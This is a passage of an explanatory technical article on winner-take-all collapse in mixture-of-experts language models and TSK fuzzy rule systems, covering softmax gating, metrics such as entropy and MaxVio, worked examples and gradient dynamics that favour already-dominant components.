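# Winner-take-all collapse in mixture-of-experts and fuzzy rule models, and the penalties used against it

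## How gated models combine experts or fuzzy rules

Mixture-of-experts networks and Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) fuzzy systems are machine-learning models that split a prediction task among many small models. For each input, one part of the system computes a weight for every small model, and the prediction is the weighted sum of their outputs. Many of the largest language models contain mixture-of-experts layers. TSK systems are usually far smaller, and each of their small models comes with a rule a person can read, which is part of their appeal. The two families have largely separate literatures, but their arithmetic is much the same. Both are prone to a training failure called winner-take-all collapse, in which a few of the small models receive nearly all the weight across the data and the rest stay barely trained.

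One set of names covers both families. A *component* is one of the small models: one expert in a mixture, one rule in a fuzzy system. The *gate* is the part that assigns the weights; in large language models its usual name is the router. A component's *activation* is the weight it receives on one input, a number between 0 and 1, and the activations of all the components on that input sum to 1. With $R$ components, write $y_r(x)$ for the output of component $r$ on input $x$ and $p_r(x)$ for its activation. The output of the whole model is then

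$$y(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{R}p_r(x)\,y_r(x).$$

What differs between the families is how the gate arrives at $p_r(x)$.

### Mixtures of experts

The mixture of experts dates from 1991, when Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a training procedure for a system of separate networks, each of which learns to handle a subset of the training cases. The gate works in two steps. It first computes a score $s_r(x)$ for each component, most simply a linear one, $s_r(x)=\beta_r\cdot x+\alpha_r$, where training sets the vector $\beta_r$ and the constant $\alpha_r$. It then turns the scores into activations with the softmax function:

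$$p_r(x)=\frac{\exp(s_r(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{R}\exp(s_j(x))}.$$

If four components have scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 on some input, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37. These sum to 11.48, so the activations are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Adding the same number to all four scores would not change the activations, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels when each is divided by the sum. Only the gaps between scores matter, and a gap of 1 always makes the higher-scoring component's activation about 2.7 times the other's.

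Because the activations depend on $x$, the mixture can represent many more functions than a fixed weighted average of the same components. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with components that each output a constant, so only the gate can make the mixture's output vary with $x$. A fixed weighted average of these constants is just another constant. With a softmax gate and linear scores, a mixture of enough constants can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired.

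### Top-k routing in language models

A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a mixture of this original, *dense* kind has to run every component on every input, and doubling the number of components roughly doubles the computation. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, avoided this increase in large networks with what is now called top-k routing. Their gate adds random noise to the scores, keeps the $k$ highest, sets the others to minus infinity, and then applies the softmax. The components outside the top $k$ get an activation of exactly zero and need not run. One of their language models had 4,096 experts and ran 4 of them per input.

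With $k=2$, the four components above would have activations of 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. Taking the softmax over all four scores, keeping the two largest activations and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same result. Some designs skip the rescaling, so the two activations would sum to 0.88. *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) includes this option in its general formula. Top-k routing also makes the output jump. If the third score rises from 0 until it just passes the second, the third component's activation jumps from 0 to about 0.27 and the second component's drops to 0. Shazeer and colleagues found these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause trouble in practice.

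In a language model, the input $x$ is the internal vector for a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. Mixture-of-experts layers replace the network's ordinary feed-forward blocks, and each layer has its own gate and experts. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) finds that current large models commonly use top-k selection of experts for each token. Total size has grown since 2017, when the largest mixture Shazeer and colleagues built had 137 billion parameters. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, selects 16 of 896 experts per token, and according to *Kimi K3* (2026), about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are used for any one token. The larger model in DeepSeek's latest series, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses 6 of 384 experts per token in each layer, plus one *shared* expert that processes every token and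 needs no gate.

Many of these routers no longer use a plain softmax. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes Kimi K3's gate, in which a linear map turns a vector of 7,168 numbers into 896 scores and a sigmoid function maps each score separately to the range from 0 to 1. The gate adds a correction specific to each expert and picks the 16 experts with the largest totals. It then computes their weights without the corrections, dividing each of the 16 sigmoid values by their sum. DeepSeek-V4 replaces the sigmoid with another positive function, the square root of a softplus, and in its first three mixture layers a fixed hash of the token's identity picks the experts. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin 535B, an openly developed model, uses sigmoid scores and rescales the weights of its 8 selected experts to sum to 2.5. This factor scales the layer's routed output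 without changing each expert's share of it.

Dividing each of a set of positive numbers $f_r$ by their total gives a softmax whose scores are the logarithms of the $f_r$, because $f_r=\exp(\log f_r)$. Sigmoid values rescaled to sum to 1 are therefore also a softmax, with the logarithms of the sigmoid values as scores. The same identity connects mixtures of experts to fuzzy systems.

### TSK fuzzy systems

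A TSK fuzzy system is a list of IF-THEN rules. With two features, a rule reads: IF $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, THEN $y=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2$. The IF part is the *antecedent* and the THEN part the *consequent*, here a linear function of the features. "Low" and "high" are fuzzy sets, which means that a value can belong to them to a degree. A *membership function* gives that degree, between 0 and 1. Cui, Wu and Huang (2019), in *Optimize TSK Fuzzy Systems for Classification Problems*, use the common Gaussian choice, a bell curve with centre $m_{r,d}$ and width $\sigma_{r,d}$ for feature $d$ in rule $r$:

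$$\mu_{r,d}(x_d)=e^{-z_{r,d}^2/2},\qquad z_{r,d}=\frac{x_d-m_{r,d}}{\sigma_{r,d}}.$$

The number $z_{r,d}$ measures how many widths the feature lies from the rule's centre.

The *firing level* $f_r(x)$ of a rule is the product of its membership degrees over all $D$ features, so one badly matched feature can bring it close to zero. The rule's activation $p_r(x)$ is its *normalised firing level*, which is its firing level divided by the sum of the firing levels of all rules. In a classifier, each consequent has one linear function per class, and the system picks the class with the largest weighted sum.

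For example, a two-rule system might estimate the heating a building needs, in kilowatts, from the outdoor temperature $x_1$ in degrees Celsius and the wind speed $x_2$ in metres per second. Both rules use widths of 5 degrees and 4 metres per second. Rule 1 covers cold, windy weather, with centres at 0 degrees and 8 metres per second, and its consequent is $y_1=20-0.5x_1+x_2$. Rule 2 covers mild, calm weather, with centres at 15 degrees and 2 metres per second, and its consequent is $y_2=12-0.4x_1+0.5x_2$. The current temperature is 5 degrees and the wind speed is 4 metres per second.

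| | Rule 1 (cold, windy) | Rule 2 (mild, calm) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of temperature | exp(−0.5) = 0.607 | exp(−2) = 0.135 |
| Membership of wind | exp(−0.5) = 0.607 | exp(−0.125) = 0.882 |
| Firing level | 0.368 | 0.119 |
| Activation | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| Consequent | 21.5 | 12.0 |

The estimate is 0.755 × 21.5 + 0.245 × 12.0, or about 19.2 kilowatts.

### The fuzzy gate as a softmax

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the firing level of a Gaussian rule is a single exponential, $f_r(x)=\exp(s_r(x))$, with

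$$s_r(x)=-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{r,1}^2+z_{r,2}^2+\dots+z_{r,D}^2\right).$$

Normalising the firing levels is then the same as taking a softmax of these scores. Each score is minus half the squared distance from the input to the rule's centre, with each feature measured in units of that rule's width. In the heating example, the scores are −1 and −2.125, and their softmax is 0.755 and 0.245. The distance has one term per feature, so the gaps between the rules' scores tend to widen as features are added, and the effects become serious in high dimensions.

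The softmax form also helps avoid division by zero. If both scores in the example were 1,000 lower, a computer would round both firing levels to zero and then divide zero by zero. The activations would still be well defined, because they depend only on the gap of 1.125 between the scores. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) therefore subtracts the largest score from every score, then computes the activations as a softmax.

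Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, build on this to argue that TSK systems and mixtures of experts are functionally equivalent. Equivalence here means that the two models compute exactly the same function with a modest number of parameters, which is stricter than the familiar result that both can approximate any function given enough parts. It requires the fuzzy system to use Gaussian memberships combined by multiplication, and the mixture's gate to use the distance scores above. It also requires each rule's consequent to be identical to the corresponding expert. The antecedents then act as the gate and the consequents as the experts.

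### Where the equivalence stops

Under those conditions the equivalence is exact, but it holds mostly in one direction. The mixture in the argument can use any tunable function as its score, so it can reproduce a fuzzy system by using the distance formula. A fuzzy system is more restricted because, as Wu and colleagues note, its gate always uses membership functions.

How much this matters for the usual linear gate depends on the widths. Expanding the square in the distance score gives a term in $x_d^2$, a term in $x_d$ and a constant. When all the rules share the same widths, the $x_d^2$ term is the same for every rule and cancels in the softmax, leaving a linear gate with $\beta_{r,d}=m_{r,d}/\sigma_d^2$ and $\alpha_r=-\sum_d m_{r,d}^2/2\sigma_d^2$. The rules in the heating example share widths, and their linear scores are $0.5x_2-2$ for rule 1 and $0.6x_1+0.125x_2-4.625$ for rule 2. At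 today's weather these are 0 and −1.125, the same gap as before. Even here the centre and widths fix the constant $\alpha_r$, whereas an ordinary linear gate learns it separately. When the widths differ, the squared terms do not cancel and the boundary between two rules curves. He and colleagues treat gates with such quadratic scores as a richer class than linear gates. For example, a rule whose widths are larger than the others' on every feature has the highest score far from all the centres in every direction, which no linear gate can reproduce.

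Top-k routing is a larger difference. A standard TSK system is a dense mixture because its Gaussian membership functions never quite reach zero, so every rule contributes to every output. Cui and colleagues use 20 rules and evaluate all of them. A language model that runs 16 of its 896 experts on a token gives the other 880 an activation of exactly zero, and they receive no training signal from that token. The equivalence Wu and colleagues establish applies to the dense mixtures of 1991, not to top-k routing.

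The equivalence is also only between the functions the two models compute, so it gives little information about how they learn. Moving a rule's centre changes its slope and its constant together, while a linear gate adjusts them independently, so two models that agree on every input can disagree after one step of training. The two models also often start training with different parameter values. A rule's centre is a point in the space of the data, and Cui and colleagues place the initial centres by *k*-means clustering, a standard way of finding groups in data. Cui and colleagues rely on the equivalence when they suggest that fuzzy systems may suffer the same collapse as mixtures of experts. The shared softmax makes this reasonable to expect, but only experiments on fuzzy systems can establish it.

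### Training the gate and the components together

Both families now commonly learn by mini-batch gradient descent. Each step takes a new, small random batch of training examples and measures the model's error on them with a loss function. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a small distance in the opposite direction.

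The gate and the components learn from the same loss, without labels for which component should handle each input. In Cui and colleagues' classifier, one cross-entropy loss on the final class prediction adjusts the centres, widths and consequents. Shazeer and colleagues likewise train the gate by back-propagation along with the rest of the network. ANFIS, an older method for fuzzy systems, can alternate between fitting the consequents by least squares with the antecedents fixed and adjusting the antecedents by gradient descent. The least-squares step takes a lot of time and memory on large data sets, which is one reason Cui and colleagues turned to mini-batches.

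The choice of loss affects how the components divide the work. The usual squared error for a fuzzy regression system compares the target with the blended output, $\left(y-\sum_r p_r y_r\right)^2$. The original mixture of experts used $\sum_r p_r\,(y-y_r)^2$, which compares the target with each component separately. If the true heating need in the example is 19 kilowatts, the blended error is only about 0.03, because rule 1's overestimate and rule 2's underestimate nearly cancel. The separate error is about 16.7, since neither rule is close by itself. The blended loss trains components to correct one another and can leave many of them active on each input, whereas the separate loss makes them compete to predict the target individually. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a direction for research, adding the two losses with an adjustable weight between them. Under either loss, the gate's gradient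 depends on how well each component already performs, so a small early lead can grow.

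## What counts as winner-take-all collapse, and how it is measured

Winner-take-all collapse is a state in which a few components hold nearly all the average activation or load across the data. A component's *average activation* is the mean of its activations over a batch or data set of $N$ inputs:

$$\bar p_r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_r(x_n).$$

An expert's *load* is the share of inputs that the gate sends to it under top-k routing, measured over many inputs. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues observed that their gate tended to give large weights to the same few experts every time. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) call this routing collapse in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, and note that the other experts get too little training.

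A gate can also be sharp on a single input, giving one component almost all the weight. This can be healthy, because the next input may go to a different component. *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) notes that inputs can each concentrate on different experts while the total loads stay balanced. Some papers still use "collapse" to mean sharpness itself. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) computes the entropy of the gate's weights on each sample and labels a value of zero "total collapse onto a single expert", a label that would also apply to a gate that sent every input only to the right specialist.

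### Four components and four inputs

A small example shows how the two ideas differ. Three gates each distribute four inputs over four components. In case A, each input puts all its weight on a different component. In case B, every input gets the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, in the same order. In case C, every input gets equal weights on all four components.

The entropy of a set of weights, $H(p)=-\sum_r p_r\ln p_r$, measures how evenly they are spread. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. For four components, it ranges from 0, when one component has all the weight, to $\ln 4=1.386$, when all are equal. The weights in case B have an entropy of $-0.97\ln 0.97-3\times 0.01\ln 0.01=0.168$. Entropy can be calculated from the average activations, or for each input separately and then averaged. The difference is the *mutual information* between input and component.

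| | Case A (own component) | Case B (same winner) | Case C (equal weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.25 each | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.25 each |
| Entropy of the average | 1.386 | 0.168 | 1.386 |
| Mean per-input entropy | 0 | 0.168 | 1.386 |
| Mutual information | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three cases, only B is collapsed and only A is specialised. In case C the gate ignores its input, so the model is a plain average of its components. Neither entropy is enough alone, because the entropy of the average is the same for A and C, and the per-input entropy is lowest in A, the healthiest case. *Do Mixture-of-Experts Routers Benefit from Ensembling?* (Veselý and Jitaru, 2026) therefore reports both, as "global" and "local" usage.

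For fuzzy systems, Cui and colleagues plot each rule's average activation on three data sets. After ordinary training, a few rules have much larger averages than the others, which is direct evidence of concentration. For one data set, Satellite, they also plot the per-input entropies. Many of these entropies are close to zero, which they take as a sign that too few rules contribute to the output. But near-zero entropies are just as compatible with case A, so only the averages are evidence of collapse.

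Suppose someone draws an input at random, then draws a component with probability equal to its activation on that input. Mutual information is how much knowing the input reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the component. It lies between zero and the entropy of the average activations. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) proves that when average use is perfectly balanced, sharper routing raises a version of mutual information built from squared activations, and equal weights on all components for every token bring it to zero.

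A high value means that the gate treats inputs differently, but not necessarily that it divides them usefully. The first mixture layers of DeepSeek-V4 pick experts with a fixed hash, which scores highly without learning anything because it always sends the same token to the same experts. The formula also does not include the components' outputs, so components that are used equally, each on its own inputs, can still be redundant.

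### Measures of concentration

Other common measures summarise how unevenly activation or selections are distributed across the components. Let $q_r$ be the share of component $r$, measured by average activation or number of selections, so that the shares sum to 1 and their mean is $1/R$. The last column of the table gives each measure's value when one component has a share of 1.

| Measure | Formula | Equal use | Case B | One takes all |
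|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number, from entropy | $\exp(H(q))$ | 4 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Effective number, from squares | $1/\sum_r q_r^2$ | 4 | 1.06 | 1 |
| Squared coefficient of variation | $R\sum_r q_r^2-1$ | 0 | 2.76 | 3 |
| Gini coefficient | $\sum_{r,j}\lvert q_r-q_j\rvert/(2R)$ | 0 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| MaxVio | $R\max_r q_r-1$ | 0 | 2.88 | 3 |

An effective number is the number of equally used components that would give the same entropy or the same sum of squares as the observed shares. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean. The effective number based on the sum of squares equals $R$ divided by one plus the square of this coefficient, so either can be calculated from the other. The Gini coefficient comes from the study of income inequality. MaxVio, short for maximal violation, is the amount by which the largest share exceeds the mean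 share, divided by the mean. Wang, Gao and colleagues introduced it, and Li, Jin and colleagues, in *The Death of z-Loss in Modern LLMs* (2026), call it the dominant test for collapse in language models. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the ratio of the largest load to the mean, which equals MaxVio plus one.

These measures can disagree sharply when there are many components. In *How to Loop MoE*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained language models that pass each token through the same layers several times. One model had a single looped layer with 64 experts. The entropy of its loads was 96.8% of the maximum, which is close to perfectly even, but its MaxVio was 3.45, meaning the busiest expert had about 4.4 times the average load. A hypothetical layer in which 8 of the 64 experts are never used and the other 56 share the work equally would have about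 the same entropy, but a MaxVio of only 0.14.

Entropy therefore changes little when one expert among many is overloaded, and MaxVio changes little when several are idle. The squared coefficient of variation depends on every share, but mostly on the large ones, and in the imaginary layer it too is only 0.14. Since starvation is the main harm of collapse, it makes sense to count the little-used components directly. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* does this by counting the experts that receive more than 1% of samples. A fixed cut-off must suit the size of the layer. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (Gor, Dave and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reference point for top-k routing, that each of $R$ experts should receive $k/R$ of the inputs. In Kimi K3, which uses 16 of 896 experts per token, that is 1.8%, so an expert with 1% of the tokens has more than half its equal share.

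Under top-k routing, a component can be chosen at most once per input, so it can hold at most $1/k$ of all selections, and MaxVio cannot exceed $R/k-1$. Shazeer and colleagues measured a collapsed model with 256 experts, 4 of them active per input, trained without any balancing penalty. The busiest expert had 17.8 times the mean load, out of a possible 64 times, so it received about 28% of the inputs. The coefficient of variation of the loads was 3.01, which corresponds to roughly 25 equally used experts. Both conversions are approximate because the reported figures are averages over several batches. A real collapse can be much less extreme than case B and still leave most of the model idle. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that no intermediate value is a universal threshold for failure.

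The result also depends on how many inputs are averaged. If case A is evaluated one input at a time, each average contains a single winner and the gate looks completely collapsed. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports MaxVio for a language model with 256 experts, 6 of them active per token. In one configuration, MaxVio was 0.92 when computed over all the data in a training step and 5.96 when computed over the small batches on individual devices. The larger figure matters for speed, because an overloaded device holds up the others. But it is weak evidence of starvation, because an expert idle in one small batch may be busy in another that contributes to the same update.

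### Counting selections and summing weights

A component's share of selections can differ from its share of activation, because a selection counts the same however small its weight. Suppose a gate with four components selects two per input. On half the inputs, it gives component 1 a weight of 0.97 and component 3 a weight of 0.03. On the other half, it gives the same weights to components 2 and 4. Each component receives a quarter of the selections, so MaxVio by count is 0. But the average activations are 0.485 for components 1 and 2 and 0.015 for components 3 and 4, so MaxVio by weight is 0.94, and components 3 and 4 have almost no influence on the output.

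Shazeer and colleagues foresaw this problem and tracked both quantities, calling the summed weight an expert's *importance*. The coefficient of variation was 0.06 for importance and 0.17 for load in one of their balanced runs, and 0.22 and 0.04 in another. Li, Jin and colleagues recommend computing MaxVio from summed weights alongside the usual count, because the count can look balanced while the weights are concentrated. Some gates can select an expert but give it a weight of exactly zero. For these, *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports one load that includes every selection and another that includes only selections with positive weight.

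Summing the weights is even more important for dense models. Every rule of a fuzzy system runs on every input, so the number of times each rule runs is perfectly even in case B. Counting only the top-weighted component on each input can instead exaggerate the imbalance. If every input gets the weights 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24, component 1 wins every time and MaxVio by count is 3, its maximum, although the weights are nearly equal.

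### Skewed data, rare components and single layers

A good gate will be uneven if the data are uneven. If 97 of every 100 inputs are of one kind and three other kinds supply one input each, a gate that sends each kind to its own component has average activations of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. These are the same as in case B, so every measure of concentration is also the same. But the per-input entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 0.168, equal to the entropy of the average activations. Dividing the mutual information by that entropy gives 1 for this gate and 0 for the gate in case B. Another check is to measure again on a sample with equal numbers of each kind. The specialised gate then produces case A, while the collapsed gate still produces case B.

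Concentration therefore counts as collapse only to the extent that the mix of inputs does not explain it. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) applies a similar check to language models by comparing the most-used experts in different subject areas. If a few experts hold most of the weight and the same ones lead in every area, the mix of subjects cannot explain the concentration. Even a specialised gate may still use its capacity poorly on skewed data. In the example, three of the four components serve 3% of the inputs, and dividing the common kind of input among more components might work better. Li's survey adds that a model may need uneven specialisation even where the hardware would run best with an even load.

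A small share also does not show that a component is dispensable. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) found a long tail of experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite with activation rates below 2% on a set of mathematics problems, some close to zero. Removing the least active 25% of experts still lowered performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) studied "super experts", a few experts that occasionally produce extremely large outputs. In a Qwen model, these received between 0.1 and 1.3 times an equal share of tokens, yet removing them left all but one of the adapted versions selected for the test unable to produce readable answers. A component's activation multiplies its output, so a component with a tiny weight can still matter if its output is large enough.

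Wang, Ma and colleagues ran a more controlled test on eight looped models. They disabled the least-used experts, which together handled about 10% of the routing, and compared the damage with that from disabling random groups of experts with the same total traffic. After training on 20 billion tokens, losing the least-used group hurt more than the random average in seven of the eight models. After 100 billion tokens, this held in only two, although a few random groups whose loss was very damaging raised the average. The least-used group was never the least damaging to disable. The result has limited relevance to collapse because these models were trained with a balancing penalty. The disabled group contained 9 to 12 of 64 experts, so its members still averaged roughly 53% to 71% of an equal share of the routing. Experts that received very little traffic from early in training could be far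 less useful.

Collapse can also affect a single layer. In experiments on models with about 50 billion parameters, Li, Jin and colleagues found that later layers were more prone to concentration, while gates in early layers tended to have only weak preferences among experts. A strong penalty on the size of the gate's scores caused a severe collapse in the last layer. Wang, Gao and colleagues report MaxVio averaged over all layers, which can hide a collapse in one of them. If 27 layers have a MaxVio of 0.04 and one has a MaxVio of 10, the average is 0.40, lower than the 0.72 they report for a model trained with an ordinary balancing penalty. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* reports MaxVio for the worst layer instead. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) plots both MaxVio and the mutual information between a text's subject area and the experts it uses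 for each layer. MaxVio was fairly steady across most layers, but specialisation by subject followed a different pattern.

In looped models, total loads can mask concentration even within one layer. Wang, Ma and colleagues give the example of a layer that sends every token to one group of experts on the first pass, to a different group on the second, and so on until every expert has been used for one pass. The total loads are equal, although the routing on each pass is as concentrated as top-k selection allows.

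## Why gradient descent favours the component already ahead

A component's activation scales how far each gradient step moves both its gate score and its own parameters. A component with more activation therefore learns faster, which can increase its activation further. This loop is often called "rich get richer", though it does not always end in collapse.

### The two gradients

Let $L$ be the loss on one input and $g=\partial L/\partial y$ its slope with respect to the mixed output $y=\sum_r p_r y_r$. For half the squared error, $\tfrac12(t-y)^2$ with target $t$, the slope is $g=y-t$. Raising the score $s_j$ slightly raises $p_j$ at the rate $p_j(1-p_j)$ and lowers every other activation $p_r$ at the rate $p_rp_j$. Adding up the effects on the output gives

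$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s_j}=p_jy_j-p_j\sum_r p_ry_r=p_j\,(y_j-y).$$

With $\theta_j$ for the parameters of component $j$, the chain rule then gives both gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=p_j\,g\,(y_j-y),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}=p_j\,g\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Gradient descent updates each component's score and parameters $\theta_j$ by subtracting a multiple of their gradients. The parameter gradient is the component's usual gradient, $g\,\partial y_j/\partial\theta_j$, multiplied by its activation $p_j$. The score gradient also contains the factor $p_j$ and depends on how far the component's output is from the mixture's. The score gradients sum to zero across components, so one score can rise only if others fall.

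Gradient descent raises a component's score when moving the mixed output towards that component's output would lower the loss, even if another component is closer to the target. In the heating example, the blended estimate was slightly too high, so gradient descent lowers the score of rule 1, which was 2.5 kilowatts too high, and raises that of rule 2, which was 7 kilowatts too low. With the separate loss used by the original mixtures of experts, the score gradient is $p_j(\ell_j-\bar\ell)$, where $\ell_j$ is the component's own loss and $\bar\ell$ is the activation-weighted average. Rule 1's score then rises instead, because rule 1 is more accurate.

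In a fuzzy system, the score gradient passes to the rule's centres and widths. The score changes with a centre at the rate $z_{r,d}/\sigma_{r,d}$ and with a width at the rate $z_{r,d}^2/\sigma_{r,d}$. The second rate is never negative, so a step that raises a rule's score on one input widens the rule as well as moving its centre towards that input. A wider rule scores higher on almost every other input too. Raising the constant $\alpha_r$ in a linear gate has a similar effect, because it raises the component's score equally on all inputs.

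### Two steps by hand

Suppose two components each output one adjustable number, starting at 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. The target is 1, both gate scores start at 0, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 1.

The activations are 0.5 each, so the mixed output is 0.1 and the error is 0.9. The first component's score rises by 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) = 0.045, and the second's falls by the same amount. Both outputs rise by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The scores are now 0.09 apart, which gives the first component an activation of 0.522.

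| | Activation of first | First output | Second output | Mixed output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| After step 1 | 0.522 | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.554 | 0.446 |
| After step 2 | 0.534 | 0.883 | 0.663 | 0.780 | 0.220 |
| Eventually | 0.546 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first component also learns faster in the second step. Its output rises by 0.233 and the other's by 0.213, so its lead in output widens from 0.200 to 0.220. But every update is proportional to the error, which roughly halves at each step, so the activation stalls near 0.546, with one output above the target and the other below it.

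In this example, the lead stops growing sooner with the separate loss. The first step again gives an activation of 0.522, but the second adds only 0.006 because the component further from the target now has the larger individual error and catches up.

The outcome changes if the error cannot reach zero. With the outputs frozen at 0.2 and 0, the first component remains better, so gradient descent on the blended loss keeps raising its score. Its activation reaches 0.97 after about 120 steps and 0.99 after about 330. The rise slows because each step widens the score gap in proportion to $p_1p_2$, which shrinks as one activation approaches 1.

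In real training, some error often remains and sustains the loop, in some cases because the components may be too simple to fit the data. In classification, the usual cross-entropy loss stays above zero for any finite output, so even a correct prediction leaves a small gradient that favours more confident components.

Top-1 routing adds a cruder form of reinforcement. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) derives the gradients for a gate that runs only one expert per input and multiplies its output by its softmax weight. If that expert classifies the input correctly, the gradient step raises its score and lowers all the others, and if it is wrong, the step does the reverse. Because the other experts did not run, the update contains no information about whether they would have done better.

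### A threshold for collapse

Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, isolates this kind of reinforcement in a model with two experts and no input. The gate divides the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ by a temperature $T$, applies the softmax and picks an expert at random with the resulting probabilities. A lower temperature makes the probabilities more unequal. After each pick, the scores change by

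$$s_i\leftarrow s_i+\eta\left(a\,[\,i\text{ selected}\,]-\gamma s_i+b_i\right),$$

where the bracket is 1 for the selected expert and 0 for the other. The selected expert gains the reinforcement $a$, both scores decay towards zero at the forgetting rate $\gamma$, and $b_i$ is a constant push from outside, such as a skew in the data.

When the step size $\eta$ is small, the random picks average out and each score follows $\dot s_i=ap_i-\gamma s_i+b_i$, where the dot denotes the rate of change. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves a single equation for the score difference $\Delta=s_1-s_2$. Since $p_1-p_2=\tanh(\Delta/2T)$, it reads

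$$\dot\Delta=a\tanh\frac{\Delta}{2T}-\gamma\Delta+h,\qquad h=b_1-b_2.$$

With no outside push, $h=0$, equal scores are always a possible resting point. Near zero, the hyperbolic tangent is almost equal to its argument, so a small lead $\Delta$ grows at the rate $a\Delta/2T$ and decays at the rate $\gamma\Delta$. Balance is stable if forgetting is at least as strong as reinforcement, and unstable if

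$$a>2\gamma T.$$

Above this threshold, the model has two stable states, one for each possible winner. Just above it, the two activations are only mildly unequal. The gap widens as reinforcement increases, but forgetting keeps the winner's activation below 1. With $\gamma=T=1$, the threshold is 2. A reinforcement of 2.2 gives stable activations of about 0.75 and 0.25, 3 gives 0.93 and 0.07, and 4 gives 0.98 and 0.02.

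### Why the lead persists

The outside push $h$ shows how firmly one side holds its lead. If $a$ is above the threshold, both lopsided states remain stable as long as $|h|$ is smaller than

$$H=2\gamma T\,(\sinh q\cosh q-q),\qquad \cosh^2 q=\frac{a}{2\gamma T}.$$

For $a=4$ and $\gamma=T=1$, $H$ is about 1.07. Suppose expert 1 is ahead and $h$ slowly falls from zero, favouring the other expert. Expert 1's activation decreases from 0.98 to 0.85 as $h$ approaches −1.07, then drops abruptly to below 0.01. Expert 1 does not regain its lead when $h$ returns to zero, but only when $h$ reaches +1.07. This dependence on past values is *hysteresis*. Two gates under identical conditions can have opposite winners because of small differences early in training.

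In the equation, crossing such a limit only replaces one winner with the other, although Kiselev describes crossing it as the condition for recovering balance. Equal activations become stable only if $a$ falls, or $\gamma$ or $T$ rises, enough to bring the model back below the threshold.

With $N$ experts, equal activations become unstable once $a$ reaches $N\gamma T$. This threshold is higher in larger layers, but it applies only to small departures from balance, and a large early disturbance can cause collapse below it. With 64 experts, balance does not become unstable until $a=64\gamma T$, yet at $a=8\gamma T$ the same equations also have a stable state in which one expert holds about 97% of the activation. An expert that reached 55%, with the rest split equally among the others, would go on to that state. Kiselev does not analyse such states and warns that the many-expert threshold cannot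 replace a full analysis.

Simulations of the random rule, with each step routing a batch of tokens, broadly agree with the theory for two experts. At $a=4$, sweeping $h$ slowly in both directions produced different loads at the same value of $h$, and the range of $h$ where this happened grew with $a$ as predicted. Kiselev also fixed $a=3$ and measured the temperature at which the difference in load reached 0.1. This was lower than the predicted $a/2\gamma$, because a lead grows very slowly near the threshold and the runs were finite, but it depended on $\gamma$ as predicted. Subtracting a term proportional to each expert's excess load lowered the effective reinforcement, and the hysteresis nearly disappeared where the formula predicted.

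These simulations check the equation against the rule Kiselev derived it from, not against gradient descent. The rule reinforces an expert for being selected, however well it performed, and $a$ is constant, whereas in the two-step example the equivalent force shrank with the error. Applying the threshold to a real network would require estimating its effective $a$, which could change throughout training. Kiselev presents the result as an analysis of a local mechanism and says it omits top-k selection, noise, interactions among many experts and the dependence of expert quality on the data. Small trained models with top-1 routing also got stuck with an unused expert in ways the smooth equation does not describe.

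### Collapse without a threshold

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, model the learning itself, as a point of comparison for a routing method of their own. Each component has a competence $\kappa_r$ that grows in proportion to its activation. Its loss $\ell_r$ falls in proportion to its competence, and its activation grows when its loss is below the average:

$$\dot\kappa_r=\alpha p_r,\qquad \ell_r=\ell_0-c\,\kappa_r,\qquad \dot p_r=\beta p_r(\bar\ell-\ell_r).$$

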